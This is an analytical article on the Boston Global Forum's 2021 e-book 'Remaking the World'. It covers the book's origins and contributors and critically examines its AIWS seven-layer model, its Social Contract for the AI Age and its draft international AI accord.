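# Remaking the World: Toward an Age of Global Enlightenment, the Boston Global Forum's 2021 book on AI and world order

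## How the book was made and who contributed

*Remaking the World: Toward an Age of Global Enlightenment* is a free e-book on artificial intelligence (AI) and world order. The Boston Global Forum, a policy forum in Massachusetts, and United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities, published it in July 2021. Its 23 chapters are speeches, policy documents and essays. Three proposals recur in them: a Social Contract for the AI Age, which lists rights and duties for citizens, governments and companies; an international accord on AI; and a model of government and economy called AI World Society (AIWS). Nguyen Anh Tuan, the Forum's chief executive, edited the book and co-wrote many of its documents.

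### The organisations behind it

Nguyen (2021), in *Remaking the World*, writes that the Boston Global Forum was founded nine years before the book, in about 2012. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the Democratic nominee for US president in 1988, chaired it. The Forum takes up one main topic a year, meets at or near Harvard University and gives awards to political leaders and scientists. Dukakis and Nguyen also ran a sister organization, the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation, which came up with AIWS in November 2017.

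United Nations Academic Impact is much larger and looser. It has linked universities and research institutes with the UN's goals since 2010, and by 2021 it had over 1,400 members in more than 147 countries. Joining is free, and a member only has to show support each year for one of the programme's ten principles, such as human rights or education for all, or for one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This arrangement doesn't let the programme commit the UN or its member states to a policy, and the Forum's Social Contract lists UN recognition as one of the steps still to come.

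The two bodies began the UN Centennial Initiative in 2019 to collect ideas for the world of 2045, when the UN turns 100. It consists of roundtables, conferences and articles on AI, cybersecurity, diplomacy and war. Most of the ideas came from the Boston Global Forum, which in *The United Nations Centennial Initiative* describes AIWS as its own contribution to the project.

A fourth organisation, the World Leadership Alliance-Club de Madrid, supplied two chapters and several contributors. It is an association of former presidents and prime ministers of democracies, which the Forum describes as the largest of its kind. Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia who led the Club from 2013 to 2019, co-chaired the AIWS activities with Dukakis. In September 2020 the Club and the Forum held a three-day online meeting on a "new social contract" for AI, with more than ten former heads of state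 and government. Tram Huong Khanh Hoa, a Vietnamese company, supported the meeting, and its chairman spoke at the opening.

### From a meeting in New York to a download

Nguyen met Ramu Damodaran, then chief of United Nations Academic Impact, in New York in 2019. Damodaran remembers that they were discussing how to mark the UN's 75th anniversary when Nguyen asked why they should not think of the UN at 100. Nguyen remembers suggesting that they gather ideas to reshape the world by 2045. Damodaran's programme then ran a series of articles on its website, curated by Nguyen, and the two decided to produce a book.

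The book was launched before its text was finished. The Boston Global Forum's *Official Launch of the e-book of the United Nations Centennial* (2021) announced the launch on 22 May, the day after Nguyen signed the introduction. Damodaran finished chapter 22 on 26 May, and the one-hour launch took place the next morning. Every speaker on the Michael Dukakis Institute's programme was a contributor to the book. The Forum promised readers the book for 21 June. Dukakis signed a foreword on 15 June, nearly three weeks after the launch, and the book was delivered on 1 July, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's press release, *Remaking the World* (2021). The free download went up on 15 July, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Remaking the World* (2021).

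Nguyen writes in the introduction that the original choice of title was "Remaking the world – the Age of Global Enlightenment". The cover has the more modest "Toward an Age of Global Enlightenment", and Nguyen gives no reason for the change. The older title still appears in the press release of 1 July and in some page headers inside the book, and the Forum's own book page uses both.

### What the chapters were before

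Nguyen split the book into a part on standards for AI (chapters 1 to 12) and a part on a "reimagined world" (13 to 23). The chapters' origins give a better idea of what kind of book it is.

| Chapter | Author | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Forum | Policy document, September 2020 |
| 2 | Nazli Choucri, political scientist at MIT | Essay with the draft accord for a Forum conference in April 2021 |
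| 3 | Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission | Award speech, 12 December 2020 |
| 4 | Stavros Lambrinidis, EU ambassador to the US | Award speech, 28 April 2021 |
| 5 | Paul Nemitz, European Commission | Remarks at the same conference |
| 6 | The Forum | Report for the G7 summit, 2018 |
| 7 | The Forum | Report on AI ethics, December 2018 |
| 8 | The Forum | Brief for the G7 summit, April 2019 |
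| 9 | Club de Madrid | Final report of the September 2020 meeting |
| 10 | Club de Madrid | Press release on that report, 16 December 2020 |
| 11 | Andreas Norlén, Speaker of the Swedish Parliament | Speech, 1 July 2020 |
| 12 | Ban Ki-moon, UN Secretary-General until 2016 | Award speech, 12 December 2016, apparently with older text |
| 13 | Nguyen and Thomas Patterson, Harvard | Essay |
| 14 | Zlatko Lagumdžija, former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina | Essay |
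| 15 | Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga | Essay |
| 16 | Žaneta Ozoliņa and Didzis Kļaviņš, University of Latvia | Essay |
| 17 | Vint Cerf, internet pioneer, Google | Speech, 21 August 2020 |
| 18 | Alex Pentland, MIT | Research essay |
| 19 | Alex Pentland | Paper from Club de Madrid discussions |
| 20 | Judea Pearl, computer scientist at UCLA | Journal article |
| 21 | Judea Pearl | Script of a talk, 23 December 2020 |
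| 22 | Ramu Damodaran | Essay, 26 May 2021 |
| 23 | Nguyen | Essay |

The book contains six institutional documents, seven speeches or sets of remarks, and ten essays or articles. Six of the seven speakers were addressing Forum events, and three of them were accepting a Forum award. Chapters 6, 7 and 12 are older than the Centennial Initiative.

Ban's chapter seems to combine two messages written a year apart. In the first half, he looks back on a decade in office and notes that the Paris Agreement on climate entered into force "last month", which fits December 2016. In the second half, he welcomes a UN meeting due on 15 and 16 December. The book's closing page of quotations also includes this passage, dated 12 December 2015.

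Five of the book's chapters repeat more or less the same text, so they are not five independent arguments for the Social Contract. The contract appears in chapter 1. The report in chapter 9 summarises it, and chapter 10 announces that report. Nguyen and Patterson restate the contract in chapter 13, and Lagumdžija copies long passages of it into chapter 14.

The later chapters are more varied. Chapter 18 has no note of origin, but it was probably new, since Pentland cites a 2021 paper in it. Chapter 19 grew out of discussions that Pentland led at Club de Madrid's invitation, with comments from people at the OECD, the World Bank, the engineering body IEEE and the World Economic Forum. In an essay on AI and culture, Damodaran discusses the "Next Rembrandt", a 2016 portrait that software composed after analysing 346 of Rembrandt's works, and treats such works as adding to human enjoyment rather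 than threatening it. Chapter 23 is Nguyen's plan for AIWS City, a digital city that was due to open in September 2021.

Pearl's two chapters are the least connected to the rest of the book. The first, then forthcoming in the *Journal of Causal Inference*, argues against the belief that all knowledge lies in the data. Pearl wants machine learning to also use human-made models of cause and effect, for three reasons. Learning from data alone is too slow when data are sparse and unreliable, as they were early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Machines also need to store knowledge in a form that can answer questions about interventions, and many forms cannot. And people organise their knowledge by cause and effect, so explanations meant for them must do the same. The second chapter comes from a debate that Montreal AI, an outside group, organised. Pearl had three minutes to speak there and printed what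 he would have said with six. The chapter defines "deep understanding" as the ability to answer three questions: what to expect after seeing something, what would happen after an action, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Pearl's chapter is unrelated to a social contract, and he does not claim a connection. Eight of the 23 chapters (3, 12, 15 and 17 to 21) do not mention the Social Contract, the AI accord or AIWS. Among the contributors to these chapters, Cerf, Pentland and Vīķe-Freiberga backed the proposals elsewhere by helping to write the Social Contract, but von der Leyen, Ban and Pearl did not.

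### The list of 25 names

The Boston Global Forum's *Remaking the World* (2021), the book page of 15 July, advertises 25 "distinguished contributors". Bookwire, a database for the book trade, enters all 25 as authors, under Nguyen, Dukakis and colleagues (2021), *Remaking the World*. Sixteen of them have a chapter under their own name, and Dukakis has a foreword and a share in the Forum's documents. The other eight have neither a chapter nor a foreword. What the book contains from them is a page each of speech excerpts in the appendix:

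- Shinzō Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, spoke in December 2015 about cybersecurity as a basis for economic growth and welcomed the Forum's work on it. AIWS did not yet exist.
- Taro Kono, then Japan's defence minister, called in December 2019 for trained and better-paid cybersecurity staff and for close work with US forces.
- Iain Duncan Smith, a British Conservative MP, compared the choice over China in July 2020 with appeasement in the 1930s.
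- Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, said at the same conference that the pandemic had not shown authoritarian government to be stronger than democracy.
- Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, argued in December 2020 that the tolerance for error in online advertising is no standard for AI in war, policing or health care.
- Robin Kelly, a member of the US Congress, wanted the US and its allies to write the rules for AI before China and Russia do.
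- Yasuhide Nakayama, Japan's state minister of defence, set out Japan's principles for "human-centric" AI in February 2021 and said that systems need a way to shut down if they misbehave.
- Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the European Parliament, said in 2021 that "a new social contract is needed" and hoped that European principles could underlie an international accord.

The excerpts from Abe, Kono, Duncan Smith and Nye do not mention AI at all. Only Kaili comes near the book's proposals.

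The list of 25 also omits ten of the nineteen people who wrote the Forum's four documents (chapters 1, 6, 7 and 8), among them the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg and the neuropsychiatrist David Silbersweig, who both worked on the Social Contract. It looks more like a list of the best-known people who had spoken at the Forum's events or written for it. Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri and Patterson are named on all four documents and are the closest thing the book has to a collective author.

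Publicity for the book gave some contributors titles they no longer held. In July 2021 the Michael Dukakis Institute listed Abe, Ban and Kono as prime minister, UN Secretary-General and defence minister, without "former", although the book's biographical notes give the dates they left office. The institute also named Vīķe-Freiberga as president of Club de Madrid, a post that Danilo Türk of Slovenia held by September 2020.

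Of the 25 contributors, 15 had a tie to the Forum, or 16 if the "History of AI Board" on which Lagumdžija sat counts as a Forum body. Seven had received one of its awards (Abe, Ban, Cerf, Lambrinidis, Pearl, Vīķe-Freiberga and von der Leyen), five held a post in the Forum itself (Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Choucri and Nye), and three more held one in a joint or offshoot project (Damodaran, Pentland and Nakayama). Among the writers of the ten essays and articles, only Ozoliņa and Kļaviņš had neither such a tie nor a part in the Forum's documents.

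A name on the list is good evidence that the person spoke at a Forum event or wrote for the book, but not that they supported its proposals. Von der Leyen used the award speech to propose a different agreement, between the EU and the US. Lambrinidis called it fundamental to be "exploring" a Social Contract, which falls short of adopting one. Nemitz, who had co-written two of the Forum's documents, pressed for something more binding than the draft accord. Even Dukakis writes in the foreword that some of the ideas will "properly" fall by the wayside. The clearest institutional backing comes from Club de Madrid, whose report from a meeting it had helped to organise ends with a commitment to "support and advance" the Social Contract.

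### Where the book went

The main event planned for the book after publication was a session at the 2021 Riga Conference, Latvia's annual forum on security and foreign policy. The Michael Dukakis Institute's advance notice, *Remaking the World*, announced a session on "the Second Age of Enlightenment" with Patterson, Pentland, Nemitz and Nguyen as speakers and Ozoliņa as moderator. All five had contributed to the book, and Ozoliņa also co-chaired the conference, which listed the book among its publications. In August, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which Pentland co-led, had published a notice titled *Alex "Sandy" Pentland Featured in U.N. Book, Upcoming Forum* (2021). The phrase "U.N. book" overstates the UN's role, since a Boston non-profit edited the volume and a UN outreach programme co-published it.

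A symposium at John Cabot University in Rome on 25 October 2022 brought in more outsiders. According to the university's *Symposium "Technology for Peace and Democracy in the Age of Global Enlightenment"*, the book "inspired and guided" the event. Seven of the twelve people on the programme were contributors and an eighth had co-written the Forum's 2018 report, but the discussion moved beyond the book, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Damodaran proposed a treaty to protect digital infrastructure in wartime, modelled on the Roerich Pact, which protects monuments and scientific institutions. Mats Karlsson, a former vice president of the World Bank and one of the newcomers, was not sure that the world was heading toward an age of enlightenment, as the book's title suggests, "but rather in an opposite direction".

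A web search for both versions of the title, together with "book review" and the Forum's name, found no review by anyone other than the book's publishers and contributors. The search did not cover citation indexes, so it is unclear whether scholars have used the book.

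## From the seven-layer model to the Social Contract for the AI Age

In chapter 14, Lagumdžija makes a historical argument for the "Age of Global Enlightenment" in the book's title. By his figures, the Black Death killed 40 to 50% of Europe's people in the 14th century, and Venice and Florence lost 60% or more. The Renaissance followed, and the Enlightenment grew out of it. Enlightenment thinkers then developed the idea of a social contract, which holds that political power is legitimate if the people living under it agree, or would agree, to its terms. Lagumdžija dates this idea to Thomas Hobbes in 1651 and Jean-Jacques Rousseau in 1762. He concludes that Covid-19 and the other crises of the time call for a "New Renaissance, New Enlightenment and New Social Contract".

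The events did happen in that order, but this doesn't show that one caused the next. By Lagumdžija's own dates, Hobbes came at least 250 years after the plague, and Rousseau more than 360 years after it. Lagumdžija says the plague also struck Asia and part of Africa, but he follows the story only in Europe. If a plague were enough to bring about a social contract, there should be examples from those regions too. He mentions printing, the compass and the growth of trade, but doesn't connect them to the plague. Some historians have made a better version of the argument, in which the plague left so few workers that wages rose and serfdom weakened in western Europe. That version depends on a far higher death rate than that of Covid-19, which killed well under 1% of the world's population.

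Lagumdžija writes that the parallel strengthens his optimism, which is reasonable because Europe did recover and flourish. But the parallel gives no reason to think that the world needs a new social contract, or that the contract should be about AI. He expects the new Enlightenment to come much faster than the old one because knowledge has grown and change has sped up, but that is a hope. He also mistakenly gives "State of Nature" as Hobbes's term for the social contract, when Hobbes used it for the lawless condition that people escape by making one.

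Chapter 1, the Social Contract itself, argues more briefly that the pandemic "urgently requires a new society", with new ways to share data and coordinate action. The pandemic is a good reason to improve public health data, but a new society is a much bigger step. The project is also older than the pandemic. Nguyen and Pentland (2019), in *AI World Society Social Contract 2020 as Framework for Peace and Security*, presented a "Social Contract 2020" in Madrid on 21 October 2019, before anyone had reported a case of Covid-19. When Nguyen and Patterson restate the contract in chapter 13, they leave out the pandemic and argue from what governments and companies already do with AI, which is a firmer basis.

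### The seven-layer model

The Forum's first set of rules for AI came two years before the contract. Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018), in *The BGF-G7 Summit Report*, called their model "aspirational and even idealistic". Chapter 6 reprints it. It has seven layers:

1. **Charter and principles.** Anything with the characteristics of AI is an "AI Citizen". It must not put any human's health, safety, dignity or freedom at risk, and it must not break the laws or social norms of the society around it. Its design must be transparent enough to show that it won't endanger humans or other AI Citizens, and it must undergo regular audits.
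2. **Ethical frameworks.** AI Citizens must be honest, respect privacy and the environment, promote tolerance and follow the ethics codes of the UN and UNESCO. They may serve only people and governments "that are themselves ethical".
3. **Standards.** A committee writes standards for data governance, accountability and the development of AI.
4. **Laws and legislation.** The Forum advises politicians on how to turn the first three layers into law.
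5. **International policies.** The Forum promotes the same ethics, standards and laws through treaties and conventions.
6. **Public services and policymaking.** AI supplies political leaders with data, evaluations and suggestions. One example is SAM, a New Zealand program that the report describes as the first AI politician.
7. **Business applications.** The Forum works with companies on good practice for products such as self-driving cars and smart speakers.

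A preview, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (2018), called the top layer the "Application Layer". Engineers use the same name for the top of their seven-layer model of computer networks, where each layer depends on the one below. Only some of the Forum's layers depend on earlier ones. Layers 4 and 5 would turn the earlier layers into law and treaties, but layers 6 and 7 are areas in which people use AI, and a government could start there without the others.

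The rules for AI Citizens are too absolute to apply as written. Any car puts people at some risk, so a strict reading would forbid the self-driving cars in layer 7. Where the law requires censorship or mass surveillance, an AI system cannot both obey the law and respect people's freedom, and the model doesn't rank these rules. It is also unclear who is responsible for a breach, because Dukakis and colleagues assume that humans remain accountable but address the rules to the machines.

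The report's most concrete demand, also in Layer 5, is that the G7 countries sign an agreement banning the development of autonomous weapons and allowing AI only for peaceful purposes. The peaceful-purposes rule goes much further than the ban, because it would also exclude military systems in which a person decides whether to fire. The report doesn't define "autonomous" or provide for inspections. It warns that even one state misusing AI would be a significant threat, which is an argument against relying on an agreement among seven allies. Perhaps for this reason, the report also calls for a UN "AI Peace Treaty" modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But software is harder to inspect than chemical stockpiles because it is easy to copy and hide.

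The demand faded in the Forum's later documents. In an ethics index from December 2018, autonomous weapons were one example of harmful investment, and the Social Contract of 2020 doesn't mention weapons.

According to the report, all seven layers would be complete by 20 February 2020, followed by applications such as an AIWS International Court and an AIWS University. The book repeats this statement in the future tense more than a year after the deadline and contains no finished version of the model. The university existed at least in name by then, since the Forum introduced Patterson as its president in May 2021. The Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Summary and Update* (2023) still describes AIWS as a seven-layer model.

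### The ethics index and the two kinds of AI citizen

The next document turned from machines to governments. Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *AIWS Report about AI Ethics*, proposed an index to measure how far a government respects human values in its use of AI. Thomas Creely, an ethicist on the Forum's standards committee, presented it at Harvard on 12 December 2018, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Introduction of the AIWS Ethics and Practices Index* (2018). The index has four categories:

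- **Transparency:** how open the government is about data, algorithms and the purposes of AI, and how far it promotes openness in others.
- **Regulation:** whether laws make public agencies use AI responsibly, restrict harmful private uses and forbid the government to use AI against political opponents.
- **Promotion:** whether the government invests in AI that serves shared human values, and stays out of autonomous weapons, propaganda and social control.
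- **Implementation:** how seriously it carries out its own rules and respects international law, democracy and human rights.

The rule on political opponents is the most useful item, because an outsider can check whether such a law exists. Most of the other items need a scale, but chapter 7 has neither a scale nor weights for the four categories. It proposes to judge governments "by the standards of the moment" and to expect more of them later. That was fair in 2018, when few countries had any AI law, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare, because a country could drop in the index without changing anything.

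Dukakis and colleagues added thirteen criteria for judging the ethics of AI, but the book reprints only twelve. It omits responsibility for mistakes: "It must be clear where liability lies when systems make mistakes." This is a serious loss because the seven-layer model had left the same question open. One of the remaining criteria is a question about what the core ethical values of AI are to be, rather than a criterion.

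The Forum's 2018 model (chapter 6) used "AI Citizen" for a machine that people have to supervise and audit, but by April 2019 its new model (chapter 8) defined an "AI-Citizen" as a person who lives and works legally in a country and respects the UN's common values. Read literally, this definition leaves out pensioners, the unemployed and undocumented migrants. The two chapters are about twenty pages apart and the book doesn't note the change, so a reader could easily apply the audit rules of chapter 6 to the people in chapter 8. The Social Contract avoids the confusion by calling the machines "AI assistants".

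### What the Social Contract contains

The contract went through several versions. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework For Social Contract 2020* (2020) announced version 1.0 on 5 May 2020, with seven authors: Choucri, Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Pentland, Silbersweig and Nghia Trong Pham of Vietnam's National Assembly Office. The 9 September version, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), omits Pham and adds Cerf, Lagumdžija, Rotenberg and Vīķe-Freiberga. It lists the ten as "signatories", while the book says only that they developed the contract. None of them signed for a government, so the document is more like a draft proposed by ten people.

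The Social Contract for the AI Age has six principles. AI must respect human rights, including dignity, the rule of law and privacy. People should consider AI systems from the viewpoints of both the individual and society. The contract should be a basis for fair and sustainable development. It should also be transparent, accountable and grounded in trustworthy data, such as the indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Communities must control their own data. Data literacy should reach all levels of society. Only the principles on human rights and data control would clearly prohibit anything.

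Most of the content is in the terms for five "power centers", among which the contract is meant to balance power.

| Power centre | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Privacy, control of their data, access to any website, free expression, a secure digital identity, education, political participation, a fair trial | Refrain from hacking, disinformation and online hate; pay taxes; supply "critical personal information" |
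| Governments | None listed | Keep their use of AI open to audit; pass laws so that AI benefits society; reward socially useful uses of AI; help communities control their data; provide a safety net; protect intellectual property |
| Businesses | Mentioned but not listed | Allow independent audits; adopt common values and data ownership rules, with penalties; use AI to share wealth |
| Civil society | A part in making the rules for AI | Monitor governments and companies; support AI users; enable data cooperatives, in which people voluntarily pool their data |
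| AI assistants | None listed | Help users comply with standards; support and supervise the other power centres, and accept supervision from them |

The book's wording is softer for governments than for companies. In the September 2020 text, "All governments implement" fair and honest AI policies, while in the book they "should implement" them. Nguyen's version adds "should" to six of the governments' duties, but businesses still "must" comply. The change may only correct clumsy English, but it gives governments, the most powerful party, the weakest obligations.

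AI assistants are an odd fifth party to the contract. A party normally has its own interests and can accept or refuse the terms, but the document doesn't claim either for the assistants. It puts them under the control of "communities of users", so they wouldn't be a separate centre of power. If communities didn't control them, the companies that build and run them probably would, and the contract has no rule for that case.

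*Remaking the World* compares the contract to TCP/IP, the shared rules by which computers on the internet send data to each other. Cerf helped design TCP/IP, so the comparison comes from someone who knows it well. Both are common standards that let very different parties deal with each other. But a computer that ignores TCP/IP can't exchange data with the others, so the standard needs little enforcement. A government that breaks the contract by censoring the internet can still trade and negotiate with everyone. TCP/IP also carries any content, good or bad, whereas the contract is entirely about values. The contract therefore needs outside pressure that TCP/IP never did.

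Some of that pressure is meant to come from trade. Companies would get incentives to trade only with firms and states that keep to the contract and back "Supply Chain 2020". The contract describes this as a new global supply chain but doesn't make clear which goods it covers, who may join or who would pay for the incentives. If it worked, the scheme would resemble a trade bloc and could cut off people in excluded countries from the digital services the contract promises to everyone.

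The document ends with six implementation steps:

1. A code of ethics for developers and users of AI.
2. A system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals.
3. Recognition of the contract by the UN, governments, companies, civil society and AI experts.
4. A UN convention on AI.
5. A Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance to enforce the contract.
6. AIWS City, a virtual city that would follow the contract's standards.

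The steps have no dates, no budget and, apart from the alliance, no body in charge. The second is the most troubling, because it would evaluate individuals by their contribution to "norms, standards, common values" and international law. In chapter 4, Lambrinidis explains that the EU's draft AI law would prohibit governments from "social scoring" their citizens. The contract doesn't specify who would run the Forum's system or what would follow from a bad score, so it is unclear whether such a ban would apply.

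The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI World Society (AIWS) Ecosystem* page claims that organizations have endorsed the contract, but this falls far short of acceptance by the UN. The Boston Global Forum has continued to build on the contract, using it in *AI World Society* (2024) as the basis for its model of a "New Democracy". The Michael Dukakis Institute now writes of a "Constitution for Humanity".

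### Chapter 13's version and the conflicts it leaves

Nguyen and Patterson's restatement in chapter 13 is clearer and in most places better. It drops AI assistants as a party, leaving four, and removes TCP/IP and Supply Chain 2020, although companies should still get incentives to deal only with those who comply. Older social contracts dealt mainly with citizens and governments, but Nguyen and Patterson explain that companies belong in this one because search engines and social media platforms now threaten privacy too. The restatement adds a right to freedom from government surveillance and bars governments from using AI to manipulate or suppress people because of their politics, religion or race. Nguyen and Patterson want an independent organisation, similar to the democracy watchdog Freedom House, to monitor and assess governments and companies, but they don't propose that it evaluate individuals.

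Two conflicts remain. Chapter 1 guarantees freedom of expression online and access to any website "without restriction", but forbids individuals to spread disinformation or online hate. Chapter 13 has much the same rules. Many democracies also limit speech, so the combination isn't absurd, but neither chapter defines disinformation, requires an intention to deceive or names a body to decide what counts. A government could therefore punish a critic for "disinformation" and claim to be following the contract. The right to a fair trial in chapter 1 would help a little, but a court would still need a definition to apply. Lambrinidis asks what use of street cameras is "necessary, appropriate and proportionate", and the contract could have applied the same test to limits on speech.

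In chapter 1, the conflict over data is smaller than it first looks, because individuals may withhold their data from businesses and their duty to supply information concerns things like the census. The contract doesn't specify whether a government may then pass that information on to companies, though it does call for "appropriate data protection". The duty is much wider in chapter 13. People must contribute data that can inform public policy and services, such as health care, provided that the state protects their privacy. Governments must let individuals control their data "while creating systems for capturing data". Nguyen and Patterson don't explain whether this control would let someone keep a medical record out of such a system.

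### Locke, Rawls and the dictators

Chapter 13 also gives the contract a philosophical foundation, but it misdescribes John Locke's theory. Nguyen and Patterson write that social contract theory begins with people who choose a system of power without knowing whether they will be among its advantaged or disadvantaged members, and that Locke reasoned from this assumption to a society that protects life, liberty and property. The assumption is the "veil of ignorance", usually associated with the American philosopher John Rawls and *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In Locke's 17th-century theory, people know who they are. They have natural rights before any government exists, consent to a government to protect those rights, and may resist it if it violates them. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) treats Locke's and Rawls's theories as separate when it judges how well AI governance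 meets the standards of each.

The mix-up matters because the Forum would have to justify the contract differently under each theory. Locke would require people's actual consent, and the six implementation steps don't include a vote or any other way for citizens to accept or reject the contract. Under Rawls's theory, it is enough that people would agree behind the veil of ignorance, but someone has to show, term by term, that they would. The ban on disinformation would probably fail that test, because a person who might turn out to be either a minister or a dissident would want to know who decides what is false before agreeing to it.

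The chapter's main evidence also has problems. Nguyen and Patterson write that AI is making authoritarian regimes more durable. They claim that the median regime lasted roughly ten years in the 1990s and now lasts twice as long. They say a study by the "Mass Mobilization Project" found that the most durable regimes are those that track their people with surveillance technology. Patterson (2021) repeated these claims in *President of AIWS University at the release of the Book*, when the Forum launched the book.

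The figures almost certainly come from *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright. They wrote that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years in the period from 1946 to 2000 and nearly 25 years in the period since. The ten-year figure therefore covers more than half a century, not only the 1990s. The Mass Mobilization Project, a collection of data on protests, was one of their sources, not the author of the study.

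The essay does support a link between technology and the survival of dictatorships. Of 91 dictatorships, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had significantly higher levels of digital repression on average. But *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), a working paper by the same three researchers that month, was more careful. It described the association between digital repression and durability as "relatively small and statistically insignificant" in their data, and said they couldn't establish whether it was causal. Causation could run the other way, since a regime that lasts longer has more time to build up its controls.

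Frantz and colleagues' measure of digital repression isn't a measure of AI either. It combines six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and setting up state-controlled alternatives to social media. Only monitoring is surveillance, and a government can shut down the internet without AI. They had a firmer finding that protests became less likely in dictatorships that increased digital repression. That would have been a better argument for chapter 13 to use, because it fits the chapter's point that people become more compliant when they know the government is watching.

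## The proposed international accord on AI

The Social Contract is not binding, so the Forum also proposed an accord for states to sign. Nguyen writes in the introduction that the accord would "bind nations to constructive uses of AI and prohibit destructive uses", with the Social Contract as its ethical basis. Dukakis had mentioned such an accord to the Associated Press in August 2018. Nazli Choucri's draft was presented at a Forum conference on 28 April 2021, and chapter 2 includes it in an essay on why the world needs an accord.

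The draft is much looser than Nguyen describes. It does not name any use of AI that a state would have to give up, and it leaves most of the difficult questions to later negotiators.

### Choucri's draft framework

Choucri starts from how little anyone knows about AI. New uses were appearing faster than rules, and there were no authoritative methods for reviewing algorithms. Choucri also mentions a possible "total loss of human control". At least 20 countries had announced AI strategies by then, and Choucri takes the overlap between them as a sign that the world would welcome an accord. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because countries want several of the shared themes, such as research, talent and skills, in order to compete with each other, and can pursue them all without accepting any limit on what they do with AI.

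Four questions organise the proposal. *What* is it? An agreement on a course of action that is fair and includes everyone. *Why* have one? To find common ground and manage threats. *Who* takes part? Individuals, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators, and analysts of ethics, none of whom may be left out. *How* would it begin? With "five basic principles", of which Choucri lists only four:

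1. Fairness and justice for all.
2. Responsibility and accountability for public and private decisions.
3. The precautionary principle for innovations and their uses.
4. Ethics in AI, drawn from what different cultures have in common.

The third, the precautionary principle, could have had the most effect. In its usual form, as in the UN's Rio Declaration of 1992, it holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious environmental harm. Choucri's version "does not push for regulation" and only supports exploring the unknown with care. A company could therefore release a risky system and still comply by describing the release as careful exploration.

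The draft has three parts: a preamble, a design and a set of operational measures. The preamble lists six premises. The first three are that AI is advancing fast and needs precaution, that states' commitment to human rights means preventing harm from AI everywhere, and that rights bring responsibilities. The other three are that the world needs a shared education programme because countries differ in computing skills, that national authorities will carry out all the measures, and that a lack of guidelines could end in chaos. The premise about national authorities matters most, because it leaves each government in charge of its own compliance.

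The proposal is for an agreement by consensus that respects national authority. Turning it into a formal accord would still require reviewing existing laws, finding ways to prevent abuses by governments and companies, settling working norms and building a system for responding to violations. Choucri cites as precedents the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and an EU "General Directive", probably the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The Budapest Convention fits better because its members agree on what to treat as a crime but prosecute it in their own courts.

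The operational measures give each kind of party its tasks:

| Party | Main tasks under the draft |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Avoid digital damage, follow codes of digital ethics, stay aware of how AI is in use, refrain from spreading malware or misinformation. In return they have rights over data, to education and to a say in AI policy |
| National governments | Implement international AI standards, educate citizens, create incentives for responsible use, protect intellectual property |
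| States together | Share AI policies, protect human rights, combat misinformation, recognise the Social Contract, set up a worldwide alliance |
| UN and other international bodies | Collect data, write education guidelines, create legal foundations for managing AI, bring parties together to design courts for AI cases |
| Companies | Allow independent audits, adopt common values and data ownership rules with penalties, support systems of sanctions |
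| Civil society | Monitor governments and companies, support data cooperatives |

Under the accord, governments are "required" to do their part, while companies are only "expected" to, which reverses the emphasis of the Social Contract. The UN is also given two odd tasks, contributing to a "Global Enlightenment Prize" and supporting AIWS City. Both are the Forum's own projects, and government negotiators would probably remove them.

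Finally, a support system would keep the accord running, with a code of ethics for developers and users, systems to monitor how governments, companies and individuals perform in their use of AI, and certification for AI assistants. A multidisciplinary scientific committee would review new AI independently and issue "directives" for its safe use. The committee is the best idea in the draft, because it would give governments a common account of what a new system can do. But Choucri doesn't specify who would appoint it, whether its directives would be binding or whether companies would have to let it examine their systems. Under the end note, no initiative may be seen to "dampen innovation or markets", but the committee would have to do so if it found a product unsafe.

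### Where to start, and with whom

Nemitz thought the draft too broad and too soft, because an accord that covers every area AI touches, from education to security, must tolerate every country's views and so ends up vague. Nemitz would look for principles that follow from the technology itself, which any state could accept, democratic or not. Examples are a requirement that AI systems do what they are supposed to do and a ban on AI built for criminal purposes, such as automated hacking.

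These rules would be binding. About 80 ethics codes for AI already existed, and Nemitz saw no use for another non-binding text, or for an agreement that served as "a marketing tool for AI". Many states should want binding rules out of self-interest, since the largest AI companies have more money than they do.

Technical principles would be easier to agree on, partly because they avoid the main dispute. A face-recognition system that reliably picks out dissidents could satisfy them, because it does what its owner intends. A ban on criminal uses could also fail to stop such a system, because governments decide what is a crime and seldom call their own intelligence services criminal. Nemitz's principles would make AI more reliable for whoever has it, which is worthwhile, but they wouldn't protect people from their own government.

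Nemitz proposes the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states finished negotiating in 1982, as a model. It covered a largely unexplored space, attracted many countries and set up a court, and Nemitz says its system for settling disputes works "fairly well". It has worked less well with great powers, since the United States has never joined and China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. An AI treaty with the same weakness would fail to bind the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI.

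Nguyen and Patterson would begin with the world's democracies, because their laws are closest to the Social Contract and they are most likely to regulate companies in the public interest. Ideally, a UN convention and a specialised UN agency would follow. Starting with democracies is probably the quickest way to get an accord with strong rights in it. But the accord would first bind the governments least likely to use AI for repression, even though chapter 13 gives authoritarian surveillance as a main reason for acting.

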